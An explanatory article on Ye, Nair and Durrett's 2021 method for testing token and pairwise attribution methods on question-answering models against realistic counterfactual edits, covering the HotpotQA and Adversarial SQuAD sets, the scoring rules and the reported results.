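# Testing attributions against realistic counterfactuals: the method of Ye, Nair and Durrett

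## What a highlighted word is taken to say about a model

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's output. For text, people usually see the scores as a heat map, with higher-scoring words shaded more heavily. Researchers build these tools because the neural networks that process language contain no rules a person could read, and the people who use or repair them want to know why a network gave a particular answer. But two methods can shade quite different words for the same answer, and there is no known correct shading to check them against.

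In 2021, Xi Ye, Rohan Nair and Greg Durrett of the University of Texas at Austin proposed a way to compare attribution methods. They use the attribution for one input to predict what the model will do after a plausible change to that input, then make the change and check the prediction. They presented the test in April as *Evaluating Explanations for Reading Comprehension with Realistic Counterfactuals*. By September they had renamed the paper *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, and it appeared under that title in November at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing.

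Ye, Nair and Durrett studied reading comprehension (RC), the task of answering a question from a given passage, called the context. An RC model receives the question and context together as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns an answer. A token attribution gives each token a single score.

### The two documentaries

The paper's motivating example comes from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need facts about more than one thing. The question is whether two films are both documentaries. The context describes each film as a documentary, and the model correctly answers yes.

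Ye and colleagues ran two token attribution methods on this answer: Integrated Gradients, which the next pages describe, and DiffMask, which learns which tokens it can hide without changing the answer. Both gave high scores to the two occurrences of "documentary" in the context. A reader who saw these scores would conclude that the model had found the genre of each film and compared them, because a person would answer the question that way.

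Ye and colleagues then replaced one or both occurrences with "romance" and ran the model again.

| First film | Second film | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| documentary | documentary | yes | yes |
| romance | documentary | no | yes |
| documentary | romance | no | yes |
| romance | romance | no | yes |

The model did not reach its original "yes" by comparing genres. The researchers had also computed a pairwise attribution, which scores pairs of tokens instead of single ones. It put most of the weight on interactions with the question and suggested that the ones involving "documentary" hardly mattered. This looks like a much worse way to answer the question than the other two attributions show, but it was the best of the three at predicting how the model would behave on the counterfactuals. This is a single example, picked to motivate the paper, and the most predictive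 attribution came from the researchers' own method, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

### Plausible, faithful, and useful for prediction

The heat map with both "documentary" tokens shaded is plausible, meaning that it looks convincing to a person, but it is not faithful, because it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers kept conflating the two properties and that doing so is dangerous. Its example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

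They also argued that nobody can check faithfulness by inspecting an explanation. A person who could tell that the heat map misdescribed the model would already understand the model and would not need the heat map. So the check has to come from the model's behavior. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. By extension, the simulatability of an explanation is how well it lets an observer make such predictions. Someone who trusted the Integrated Gradients heat map would have wrongly expected "no" for all three altered versions, while someone who trusted the pairwise attribution would have correctly expected no change.

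If an attribution helps predict a model's behavior, that is evidence that the attribution is faithful, but not proof. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that shades random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust answers with shaded punctuation, but the shading has nothing to do with how the model works. Ye, Nair and Durrett's 2021 test is less vulnerable to this problem because it scores predictions about the model rather than users' success. But an attribution could still predict a model's behavior without reflecting how the model reasons.

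### Why people read a highlight as a prediction

Ye and colleagues' main stated assumption is that an explanation should describe what the model does on realistic counterfactuals, not just look plausible. A realistic counterfactual is a changed version of the original input that could plausibly occur as a real input. They base this assumption on the view that people take a highlight to mean that the output might change if that part of the input changed.

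For that view they cite Miller (2017), whose *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* surveys what philosophers and psychologists have found about everyday explanation. On one long-standing account, an event C caused an event E if E would not have happened without C. People seem to reason this way. Miller describes an experiment in which participants watched two balls collide and judged whether the collision had caused one of them to go through a gate or miss it. Eye-tracking showed that participants followed the path the ball would have taken without the collision.

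Miller's other relevant finding is that explanations are contrastive. People usually want to know why P happened rather than some Q they expected, and a good answer cites what makes the difference between the two. In Miller's running example, a program labels a picture as a spider, a user asks why it is not a beetle, and the answer is that the animal has eight legs where a beetle has six. Anyone given that answer will expect a six-legged animal to get a different label. Someone who wonders why the RC model answered "yes" rather than "no", and sees "documentary" shaded twice, will draw the same kind of conclusion.

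Miller wrote about how people explain things to one another, not about highlighted tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss how people interpret models. They borrow the term "social attribution" from psychology for the intentions and habits that people read into behavior, and argue that people do the same with models. A user who notices that a translation system always makes "doctor" masculine may conclude that it believes all doctors are men. Highlighted text can lead users to similar conclusions, which can be wrong even when the highlight is faithful in the accepted technical sense.

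Jacovi and Goldberg's evidence concerns models that first select some words and then predict from those words alone, so the highlight is provably everything the predicting half receives. They trained a separate classifier to guess the model's decision from the positions of the selected words, without seeing the words themselves. On a news-topic task where chance is 25%, it guessed right between 35% and 42% of the time, depending on how they had trained the model. The pattern of highlighting therefore carried information about the label that no reader would think to look for. They note that this does not prove the predictor used that information, only that nothing rules it out. Ye and colleagues concluded that token scores have no consistent meaning for the people who look at them, so they picked one meaning, the counterfactual one, and tested against it.

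### How three common methods compute their scores

The familiar token attribution methods already rely on a kind of counterfactual. They compute scores by running the model on altered inputs or estimating how its output would change, but those altered inputs can be unrealistic.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with random words removed and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

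SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. As Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set it out, the score of token *i* is the change in output when *i* joins a subset *S* of the other tokens, averaged over all such subsets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

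Here *F* is the full set of tokens, and *f(S)* is the model's output when only the tokens in *S* are present and the rest are replaced with some stand-in. The number of subsets doubles with every token, so SHAP usually works from a sample of them. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, but derives the weights from the formula above, whereas LIME's weights are chosen by judgment.

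Integrated Gradients removes nothing outright. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a blank baseline *x′*, which for text can be an embedding of all zeros. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input *x*, and add up along the way how sensitive the output *F* is to each number:

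$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the blank one. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this baseline with an intuition that Miller also describes, that people imagine something absent when they blame it for an outcome.

None of these altered inputs is text that anyone would write. LIME and SHAP give the model passages with words missing, and Integrated Gradients gives it embeddings partway between an empty baseline and "documentary", which match no real word. All three therefore measure the effect of removing a word, either at once or gradually. A reader of the heat map is instead imagining that the film is a romance, so a method can mislead that reader even when it accurately measures the effect of removing "documentary".

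### Why not test by deleting words

Before 2021, researchers had a standard test for attributions that also relied on deletion. In an erasure test, the experimenter removes the highest-scoring tokens and checks that the model's answer changes, or removes the lowest-scoring ones and checks that it does not. The procedure takes little compute, needs no human labor, and works on any input.

Ye and colleagues reject masking as a test for reading comprehension (RC) because masking a fact in the question often turns the question into nonsense. A film review that has lost an adjective is usually still a film review with a recognizable opinion. But if "documentaries" is removed from a question about whether two films are both documentaries, there is no question left. If "documentary" is removed from the context instead, the sentences may still read well enough, but the passage no longer settles the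 answer. No one can say what a good model ought to do in either case, so it is hard to learn much from what this one does. If the answer flips, the model may have been relying on the deleted word, or it may have behaved erratically on an input unlike anything in its training.

Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, had found the same ambiguity with images. When an experimenter scrambles the top-scoring pixels, the model's confidence may fall only because the picture has become unnatural. They reported that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of an unnatural input from those of a bad model or a bad attribution method, so they justified their method with axioms instead. They also suspected that the combinations of real and blank input required by SHAP-style averaging could distort its scores. Ye and colleagues raise the same concern about Integrated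 Gradients because it uses intermediate embeddings.

Realistic edits remove much of the ambiguity. With "romance" in place of "documentary", the passage is ordinary English and the right answer is plainly "no", so if a model still answers "yes", that reveals something about the model. A model's behavior on mangled text is also a fact about the model, and a complete account of its workings would cover it, but it matters little to someone who wants to know how the model will handle the next real question. Ye and colleagues set aside most adversarial attacks on similar grounds, since few correspond to a threat that anyone faces in practice.

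Ye, Nair and Durrett acknowledge that their edits are imperfect. One of the films is about smoking, and they concede in a footnote that a romance film about smoking is fairly unlikely. They consider producing flawless counterfactuals extremely hard, because it would take deep knowledge of which combinations of facts make sense in the world. They argue that the edited passages are still realistic enough that a robust model should get them right. That seems fair for this example, because the passage states the genre outright and the question remains easy however odd the film is.

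### What was new

Both parts of the test existed before 2021. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi, Basmov and colleagues (2020) proposed grading models on small groups of similar inputs, which they named contrast sets. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every member right. The documentary model fails because it gets only one of four right. Ye and colleagues use the same kind of set to grade the attribution, which does well if a reader could anticipate that failure from it.

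Hase and Bansal had already tested simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs. They collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 trained undergraduates about models that classified film reviews and income records. In one of their two tests, the students saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the output on an edited version of that input. Without explanations they were right 63% of the time. LIME added about five points, too few to distinguish from chance with that many responses. Only one of the five kinds of explanation, which compares an input with similar known cases, gave a statistically reliable gain on edited inputs, of between nine and ten points. The students' ratings of how good the explanations were did not predict how much the explanations helped, which is what one would expect if an explanation can be plausible without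 being useful.

Ye and colleagues write that they were the first to consider building contrast sets for evaluating explanations. The claim needs a narrow reading, because Hase and Bansal had already asked people to predict a model's behavior on altered inputs from an explanation of the original. Those alterations were random, whereas each set of edits in the 2021 paper tests a stated hypothesis about the model, for instance that it compares the two films' genres. The 2021 paper also replaces the human predictor with a fixed rule that turns each attribution into a single number, which is used to make the prediction. This makes it practical to compare many methods on the same examples, without the wide error margins of a study with 32 participants. It also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness, although people still have to choose the rule.

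## Building the counterfactual sets and scoring an explanation

The documentary example covers a single question, and a comparison of methods needs many. For each one, Ye and colleagues take the original input, called the base example, and group it with its realistic counterfactuals to form a counterfactual set. The procedure runs as follows:

1. State a hypothesis about the model that could hold for some inputs and fail for others, such as "the model compares the two films' genres".
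2. Build counterfactual sets in which the model's answers will settle whether the hypothesis holds.
3. Run the model on every member of each set and record a behavior label, *z*, which is 1 if the hypothesis holds on that set and 0 if it does not.
4. Run the attribution method on the base example alone and reduce its output to one number, the factor *f*, which measures how much weight falls on the part of the input that the hypothesis concerns.
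5. Predict *z* by checking whether *f* is above or below a threshold.
6. Report how well the predictions match the labels, as simulation accuracy and simulation AUC (both explained below).

The restriction in step 4 matters most. If the attribution method could also run on the altered inputs, the test would no longer show whether an explanation of the original input helps a reader predict the model's behavior on the altered ones.

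Ye and colleagues ran this procedure in three settings. Two use questions from HotpotQA, and the third uses an existing collection of attacks on reading comprehension models.

| Setting | Sets | Inputs, including base examples | *z* = 1 when | Sets with *z* = 1 | A high *f* predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA yes/no | 50 | 200 | at least one edit changes the model's answer | 26 | *z* = 1 |
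| HotpotQA bridge | 50 | 150 | neither added sentence changes the answer | 22 | *z* = 0 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 276 | 1,506 | no added sentence changes the answer | about half | *z* = 1 |

A changed answer counts in the model's favor in the yes/no setting and against it in the other two, because only the yes/no edits change the correct answer.

### Yes/no questions: swapping the properties

HotpotQA contains about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Some are yes-or-no questions that compare two things. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, explain that they added these because other comparisons are often too easy. A reader can tell which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC is from the UK from the article on Iron Maiden alone, but has to read both articles to tell whether the bands are from the same country.

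One of the questions in the 2021 test is whether Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts were both from Germany. The context calls Walter a German physicist and Eyharts a brigadier general in the French Air Force. "German" and "French" are the property tokens, the words in the context that state the property in question. Putting either word in either place gives four versions:

| Walter | Eyharts | Correct answer |
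|---|---|---|
| German | French (original) | no |
| German | German | yes |
| French | German | no |
| French | French | no |

If the two things already share a property, the researchers pick a second value by hand. For example, they chose "English" for a question about whether two American filmmakers have the same nationality. Either way, the four versions don't all have the same correct answer, so a model that compares the properties should change its answer at least once.

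The model was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, trained to answer HotpotQA questions. Overall, it scored about as well on the dataset as other strong RoBERTa systems, but it gave the same answer to all four versions in 24 of the 50 sets.

The label is less specific than the hypothesis. A model that looked only at Eyharts and answered "yes" whenever the passage called him German would change its answer and get *z* = 1 without comparing anyone. Ye and colleagues chose a two-way label because they saw two clear patterns in these small sets: the property tokens either mattered to the model or did not. That is reasonable, but *z* = 1 is better read as "the model's answer depends on these words" than as "the model compares the properties".

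A label of *z* = 0 can also be ambiguous. The versions that make Walter French still call him Ulrich Hans Walter and mention the DFVLR, a former German aerospace agency. If a model inferred his nationality from those clues, the edit might not affect its prediction, and it would get the same label as a model that did not use nationality at all.

The researchers also found the property tokens by hand. They went through 61 questions to get 50, skipping those that compare abstract concepts with no explicit property tokens. One skipped question asked whether two Chinese places are coastal cities, a fact not given directly in the context. The results therefore cover questions where the relevant fact is a word that someone can identify and replace, and where attributions are also most likely to be easy to read.

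### Turning an attribution into one number

For the yes/no questions, *f* is the total weight on the property tokens. Call the set of property tokens *P*. With *sᵢ* for the score of token *i* and *sᵢⱼ* for the score of the pair *i* and *j*, the token and pairwise versions of the factor are

$$f_{\text{token}} = \sum_{i \in P} s_i \qquad\qquad f_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{i \in P \,\lor\, j \in P} s_{ij}$$

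The second sum takes in every pair with at least one property token in it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a token method gives 0.10 to "both", 0.30 to "Germany", 0.25 to "German" and 0.15 to "French". The last two are the property tokens, so *f* is 0.40. Suppose a pairwise method gives 0.50 to the pair "both" and "Germany", 0.20 to "Germany" and "German", 0.10 to "German" and "French", 0.05 to "both" and "French", and nothing to any other pair. The last three of these four pairs include a property token, so *f* is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35.

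In both cases, a larger *f* is a reason to expect that changing the nationalities will change the answer. But 0.40 from one method and 0.35 from another are not on the same scale, so each method gets its own threshold.

### Bridge questions: adding a tempting sentence

Most HotpotQA questions are bridge questions, which require the reader to identify one thing to find out about another. For example, to find out what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, the reader is meant to identify the actress and then look up her career.

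Many bridge questions have a shortcut. In the standard version of the task, each question comes with the two paragraphs it was written from and eight irrelevant ones. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, noticed that only one actress in the ten paragraphs for this question had held a government position, so a reader can ignore the film. They sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 required combining two paragraphs. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that models could often locate the answer by matching words in the question to a single sentence. Strong models did much worse when the researchers altered the context to prevent this.

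Ye and colleagues use the shortcut as their hypothesis. They call the main body of the question, "What government position was held by the woman", its primary part and treat the clause about the film as secondary. They then add a sentence that answers only the primary part, in this case that Hillary Clinton served as secretary of state. Clinton did not play Corliss Archer, so the correct answer stays the same, but the model switched its answer to "United States secretary". The researchers consider the addition realistic because a search system that collects passages for a model could easily return such a sentence.

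Two of the researchers each wrote one sentence for every question, and the model received the sentences separately. At least one of the two sentences changed the model's answer on 28 of the 50 questions (56%). The sets for those questions get *z* = 0, because the hypothesis is that the model reasons correctly and does not rely on the shortcut.

The factor is the primary part's share of the whole question's importance. With *P* now standing for the tokens of the primary part and *Q* for all the tokens of the question,

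$$f_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} s_i}{\sum_{i \in Q} s_i} \qquad\qquad f_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in P \,\lor\, j \in P} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in Q \,\lor\, j \in Q} s_{ij}}$$

If the primary part had a total score of 0.6 and the rest of the question 0.2 (again invented numbers), *f* would be 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A high share suggests that the model makes too little use of the secondary part and that a misleading sentence will lead it to a wrong answer, so here a high *f* predicts *z* = 0.

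In the pairwise version, a pair that links a primary token to a secondary one counts fully toward the primary part's share. The formula therefore treats a connection between "the woman" and "Corliss Archer" as a sign of the shortcut, even though the question requires the model to make that connection. In the token version, positive and negative scores may nearly cancel in the denominator when a method produces both, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can. The ratio then becomes very large or changes sign for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

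Writing the sentences by hand let the researchers target a particular shortcut with each one and keep it grammatical. The automatic edits in Hase and Bansal's earlier study produced a film "vibrant with devoid events", and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that their altered reviews were often unlike anything a reviewer would write. But hand-written edits can also be unrealistic. One HotpotQA question asks what the football statistics body IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The two added sentences say that it voted Robert Lewandowski the best striker that year, when he was four, and Michael Jordan the best NBA player. A model could reject these using general knowledge of sport, whether or not it used the secondary part of the question.

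### Adversarial SQuAD: reusing someone else's attacks

The third setting reuses distracting sentences that Jia and Liang (2017) built for SQuAD, a large set of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Their method, AddSent, first alters the question. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. The method then picks a fake answer of the right type and turns the altered question into a statement, such as that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Five crowd workers independently correct the sentence's grammar, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer. Each surviving sentence is added separately to the end of the paragraph. Across sixteen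 models published by 2017, the most damaging sentence for each question cut the average score from 75 to 36 out of 100.

Ye and colleagues kept the questions with more than three surviving sentences, which left 276 sets. They labeled a set *z* = 1 if the model resisted every attack in it. All the sentences in a set are corrections of the same raw sentence, so its four or five attacks test only one distraction in different wordings.

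The factor is the total score on the question's proper nouns and numbers, computed with the same sums as in the yes/no setting. For a question about which Florida stadium was considered for Super Bowl 50, these are "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". A model that uses these words should reject the added sentence, because it is about something else. A part-of-speech tagger finds the words automatically, which removes one source of human judgment. But AddSent also replaces ordinary nouns and adjectives. In the television example, a careful reader could reject the added sentence because it says "foreign" instead of "domestic", but *f* would not include the score on that word.

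### How much depends on the choice of *f*

Ye and colleagues wrote a separate rule for computing *f* in each setting. A low score can therefore mean either that the attribution is uninformative or that the rule discards the information in it. A person looking at the whole heat map might notice a pattern that a sum over a few tokens would miss. The researchers accept that their simple rules cannot connect explanations to behavior perfectly. They considered training a model to make the predictions instead, but had too few counterfactual sets.

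The rules also limit which hypotheses the test can cover. When the researchers changed the order of the paragraphs in the context, the model's answer often changed. They suspect that the model had learned to favor certain positions, for example because the answer tends to appear in the first paragraph. None of the attribution methods they tried can express such a preference, so there was no *f* to compute. A sensible *f* exists in all three published settings, and a method that does well on them may still reveal nothing about other causes of a model's behavior.

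### Simulation accuracy and simulation AUC

Once every set has an *f* and a *z*, scoring is simple. Take six sets with invented values, ordered from the highest *f* to the lowest, in a setting where a high *f* predicts *z* = 1:

| *f* | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Simulation accuracy is the share of labels predicted correctly at the best threshold. A threshold of 0.65 predicts five of the six labels correctly, and no other threshold does better, so simulation accuracy is 83%.

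Simulation AUC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen set with *z* = 1 has a higher *f* than a randomly chosen set with *z* = 0. Here, *f* orders eight of the nine such pairs correctly, and the exception is the pair with 0.4 and 0.6. Simulation AUC is therefore 89%, while guessing would average 50%. In the bridge setting, a high *f* predicts *z* = 0, so the direction is reversed.

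Simulation accuracy can be inflated because the researchers choose the threshold using the same labels they then use to score it. With 50 sets, there are up to 51 different places to put the threshold, and one of them will usually score well by luck.

The paper does not give the score that a worthless explanation would get under this rule. The following calculation is this reference's own and needs only the label counts. In the yes/no setting, 26 sets have *z* = 1 and 24 have *z* = 0. When the threshold is above every *f*, the prediction is always *z* = 0, and 24 predictions are correct. As the threshold drops past one set at a time, each set with *z* = 1 adds one correct prediction and each set with *z* = 0 removes one. The count starts at 24, rises and falls, and ends at 26. Simulation accuracy is the highest count divided by 50.

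If *f* is unrelated to *z*, every ordering of the labels is equally likely, and the task is to count the orderings that reach a given height, say 32 correct. A standard trick called the reflection principle does this. Take any path that reaches 32, and reverse every step after it first gets there, so that ups become downs and downs become ups. The original path ended at 26, six below 32, so the reversed one ends at 38, six above. Every path from 24 to 38 has to pass through 32, so each one matches exactly one of the original paths. Such a path has 32 steps up and 18 down. The same argument works for any number *c* from 26 upward:

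$$\Pr(\text{at least } c \text{ correct out of } 50) = \binom{50}{c} \Big/ \binom{50}{26}$$

For *c* = 32, or 64% accuracy, this comes to 0.149, so a worthless explanation would reach 64% or more about 15% of the time. Its average accuracy would be about 58%, and it would reach 70% only about 2% of the time. The average is about 60% for the bridge questions, where the labels are less evenly split, and about 54% for the 276 SQuAD sets, where luck has less effect.

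Ye and colleagues use two baselines in place of the unaided students in Hase and Bansal's study. One always predicts the more common label, which gives 52.0% accuracy on the yes/no questions. The other uses the model's confidence in its original answer as *f*. Its accuracy is 12 points higher, at 64.0%, but its AUC is 49.8%, so confidence ranks the sets no better than chance. An accuracy of 64% on these 50 sets is therefore weak evidence that a method is informative.

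Medical researchers know this bias well, because they often choose a diagnostic test's cutoff and measure the test's accuracy on the same patients. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this bias by drawing thousands of simulated studies from the records of 44,503 people. Choosing the best cutoff within each simulated study exaggerated the share of depressed people that the questionnaire detects, especially in small samples. They also describe an earlier study of a different questionnaire, where the average exaggeration was 7 percentage points with 100 participants and 1 point with 1,000.

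The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on some of the data and score it on the rest. Even with only 50 sets, one can choose the threshold on 49, predict the label of the one left out, and repeat this for each set. The *cutpointr* software (Thiele and Hirschfeld, 2020) estimates performance on new data by repeatedly resampling the existing data. AUC avoids the problem because it depends only on how *f* ranks the sets, but it is still noisy with so few sets. With 26 sets of one label and 24 of the other, the AUC of a random ordering has a standard deviation of about eight points, so about one in six methods that ranked the sets at random would score above 58%.

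## The attribution methods compared and how they scored

Ye and colleagues tested seven attribution methods. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DiffMask give one score per token. Archipelago, attention attribution and the researchers' own method, layer-wise attention attribution (LAtAttr), score pairs of tokens. The researchers included pairwise methods because answering a question from a passage largely involves connecting words in the question with words in the passage, and single-token scores cannot show those connections.

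### Two methods that hide tokens

DiffMask looks for tokens that a model could do without. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, designed it to fix a flaw in methods that search for the smallest part of an input that preserves the answer. In their example, a model decides whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 still produces the answer "more 8s", so the search attributes the answer to that digit alone, although the model had to count every 8 and every 1.

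DiffMask trains a small second network to read the model's internal representation of the input and choose which tokens to replace with a neutral stand-in. Training rewards this network for replacing as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. A token's score is the probability that the network keeps it. On the digit task, the scores spread evenly over the 8s and 1s, as they should.

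Archipelago hides far more. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, define the score of a group of tokens *I* as

$$\phi(I) = f(x^{*}_{I} + x'_{\setminus I}) - f(x')$$

where *x\** is the real input and *x′* is a blank one. The first term is the model's output when only the tokens in *I* are real, and the second is its output when everything is blank. In the phrase "not very bad", the score for "very" and "bad" comes from running the model on those two words without "not", which would otherwise interfere.

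Showing the model only the pair of words being scored works tolerably for sentiment, since "very bad" is still an opinion. In reading comprehension, it is the most extreme form of the deletion problem. To score the pair "Germany" and "German", Archipelago blanks out the rest of the question and passage, which leaves the model with no question to answer.

### Scoring the links inside the model

Attention attribution changes the model's internal computations instead of the text. RoBERTa is a transformer, a network made of stacked layers. In each layer, information passes between tokens, and a number called an attention weight sets how much passes from token *j* to token *i*. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads, which operate in parallel.

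Attention weights already score pairs of tokens, in a sense, but a large weight does not mean that the link between two tokens affects the answer. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a language model that judged two sentences to contradict each other. The markers that separate the sentences received a lot of attention but contributed little to the judgment. The links that contributed most were between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other.

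To measure contribution, Hao and colleagues apply the idea behind Integrated Gradients to the weights instead of the token embeddings. As Ye and colleagues set the method out, with *A* for all the attention weights in the model and *F* for its output,

$$\text{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A}\, d\alpha$$

At α = 0 no token receives information from any other, and at α = 1 the model runs normally. The integral adds up how sensitive the output is to each attention weight as α goes from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies each total by the weight itself. Summing the results over all heads and layers gives the score *sᵢⱼ* for a pair of tokens.

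Hao and colleagues checked the scores by removing heads. Accuracy dropped extremely when they removed the two highest-scoring of the twelve heads in each layer, and choosing the heads by average attention weight instead had a smaller effect.

### Changing one layer at a time

Ye and colleagues object to scaling all the layers together. Integrated Gradients treats its inputs as independent, which is reasonable for image pixels but not for attention weights, because a higher layer computes its weights from what the lower layers pass up. Forcing every layer to 30% of its usual weights puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself. It also means the method measures the effect of a lower-layer link while the higher layers that should carry that effect are running at 30%.

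LAtAttr scales one layer, ℓ, and lets the model compute the attention in all the others as usual:

$$\text{Attr}(A_\ell) = A_\ell \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/\ell}(\alpha A_\ell)}{\partial A_\ell}\, d\alpha$$

The subscript on *F* indicates that the experimenter controls only layer ℓ. The procedure runs once per layer, and the scores are again summed over heads and layers.

A toy model with one link per layer shows the difference. Its output is *F* = *a*₁*a*₂, and its second layer normally sets *a*₂ equal to *a*₁. Both are 0.8, so *F* is 0.64.

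- **Joint scaling** sets both weights to 0.8α and treats them as unrelated. The sensitivity of *F* to *a*₁ is then 0.8α, which averages 0.4 along the path, so *a*₁ gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. By symmetry, *a*₂ gets 0.32 too.
- **Layer-wise scaling** of the first layer lets *a*₂ follow *a*₁, so *F* is *a*₁ squared. Its sensitivity to *a*₁ is 1.6α, which averages 0.8, and *a*₁ gets 0.64. Scaling only the second layer leaves *a*₁ at 0.8, and *a*₂ also gets 0.64.

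Each layer-wise score is the amount the output would fall if that link were cut. The drawback is that these scores add up to 1.28, twice the output of 0.64, while the joint scores add up to exactly the output.

Joint scaling can misrank links because it shrinks some scores more than others. For example, if a second-layer link *b* of 0.4 also contributes directly to the output, then *F* = *a*₁*a*₂ + *b*. Joint scaling scores *b* at 0.40 and *a*₁ at only 0.32, but cutting *a*₁ would reduce the output by 0.64, while cutting *b* would reduce it by 0.40. Layer-wise scaling ranks them correctly. The problem gets worse with longer chains. If ten links in ten layers multiplied together, joint scaling would give each a tenth of the output.

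It is unclear how much of this method is new. Hao and colleagues wrote their integral for the heads of a single layer, starting from a point where tokens do not attend to each other "in a layer". Read literally, that is already close to LAtAttr. Ye and colleagues, however, describe and improve on a version that scales every layer at once.

### The scores

All figures are percentages, and an AUC of 50 is guessing.

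| Method | Yes/no accuracy | Yes/no AUC | Bridge accuracy | Bridge AUC | SQuAD accuracy | SQuAD AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Baselines* | | | | | | |
| More common label | 52.0 | – | 56.0 | – | 52.1 | – |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 | 49.8 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| *Token attributions* | | | | | | |
| LIME | 72.0 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
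| Integrated Gradients | 72.0 | 75.2 | 72.0 | 77.9 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 | 60.2 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 57.6 | 53.6 |
| *Pairwise attributions* | | | | | | |
| Archipelago | 56.0 | 53.2 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 56.2 |
| Attention attribution | 66.0 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| LAtAttr | 84.0 | 87.9 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 72.1 |

LAtAttr had the highest accuracy in every setting, but its lead was large only on the yes/no questions, where it predicted 42 of the 50 labels and the best token methods predicted 36. It also led there by almost 13 points in AUC. On the bridge questions, it beat SHAP by one question, 39 to 38. On SQuAD, it was ahead of ordinary attention attribution by about two sets in 276, but slightly behind it on AUC.

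Ye and colleagues tested the gaps between the methods' scores by bootstrap resampling, which recomputes the scores on many random redraws of the sets. LAtAttr's lead over every other method was statistically significant on the yes/no questions. On the bridge questions, its lead over SHAP, Integrated Gradients and attention attribution was not statistically significant. The researchers describe these as tests of accuracy but print the significance marks beside the AUC figures, so it is unclear which measure they tested.

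The clear win therefore rests on 50 questions, one model and a method that the researchers designed. They also built the yes/no sets and chose the rule for computing *f*. None of that makes the result wrong, and a gap this size is unlikely to be pure luck, but other researchers still need to replicate it.

The three popular token methods, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, did better than their reputation as misleading heat maps might suggest. Each scored 72% on the yes/no questions, and by the chance calculation in the previous section, a worthless explanation would reach that score less than 1% of the time. Still, someone who relied on any of them would have been wrong about the model on 14 of the 50 questions, even with a threshold fitted to those same questions. On SQuAD, the model's F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell from 92.2 on ordinary questions to 68.0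 on the adversarial ones. Integrated Gradients was only about three points more accurate there than the model's confidence.

DiffMask did poorly throughout. Ye and colleagues think this is because it identifies the tokens the model needs and scores them all highly, so its scores do not distinguish important tokens from merely necessary ones. They acknowledge that a different rule for *f* might improve its results.

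### Whether pairs explain the lead

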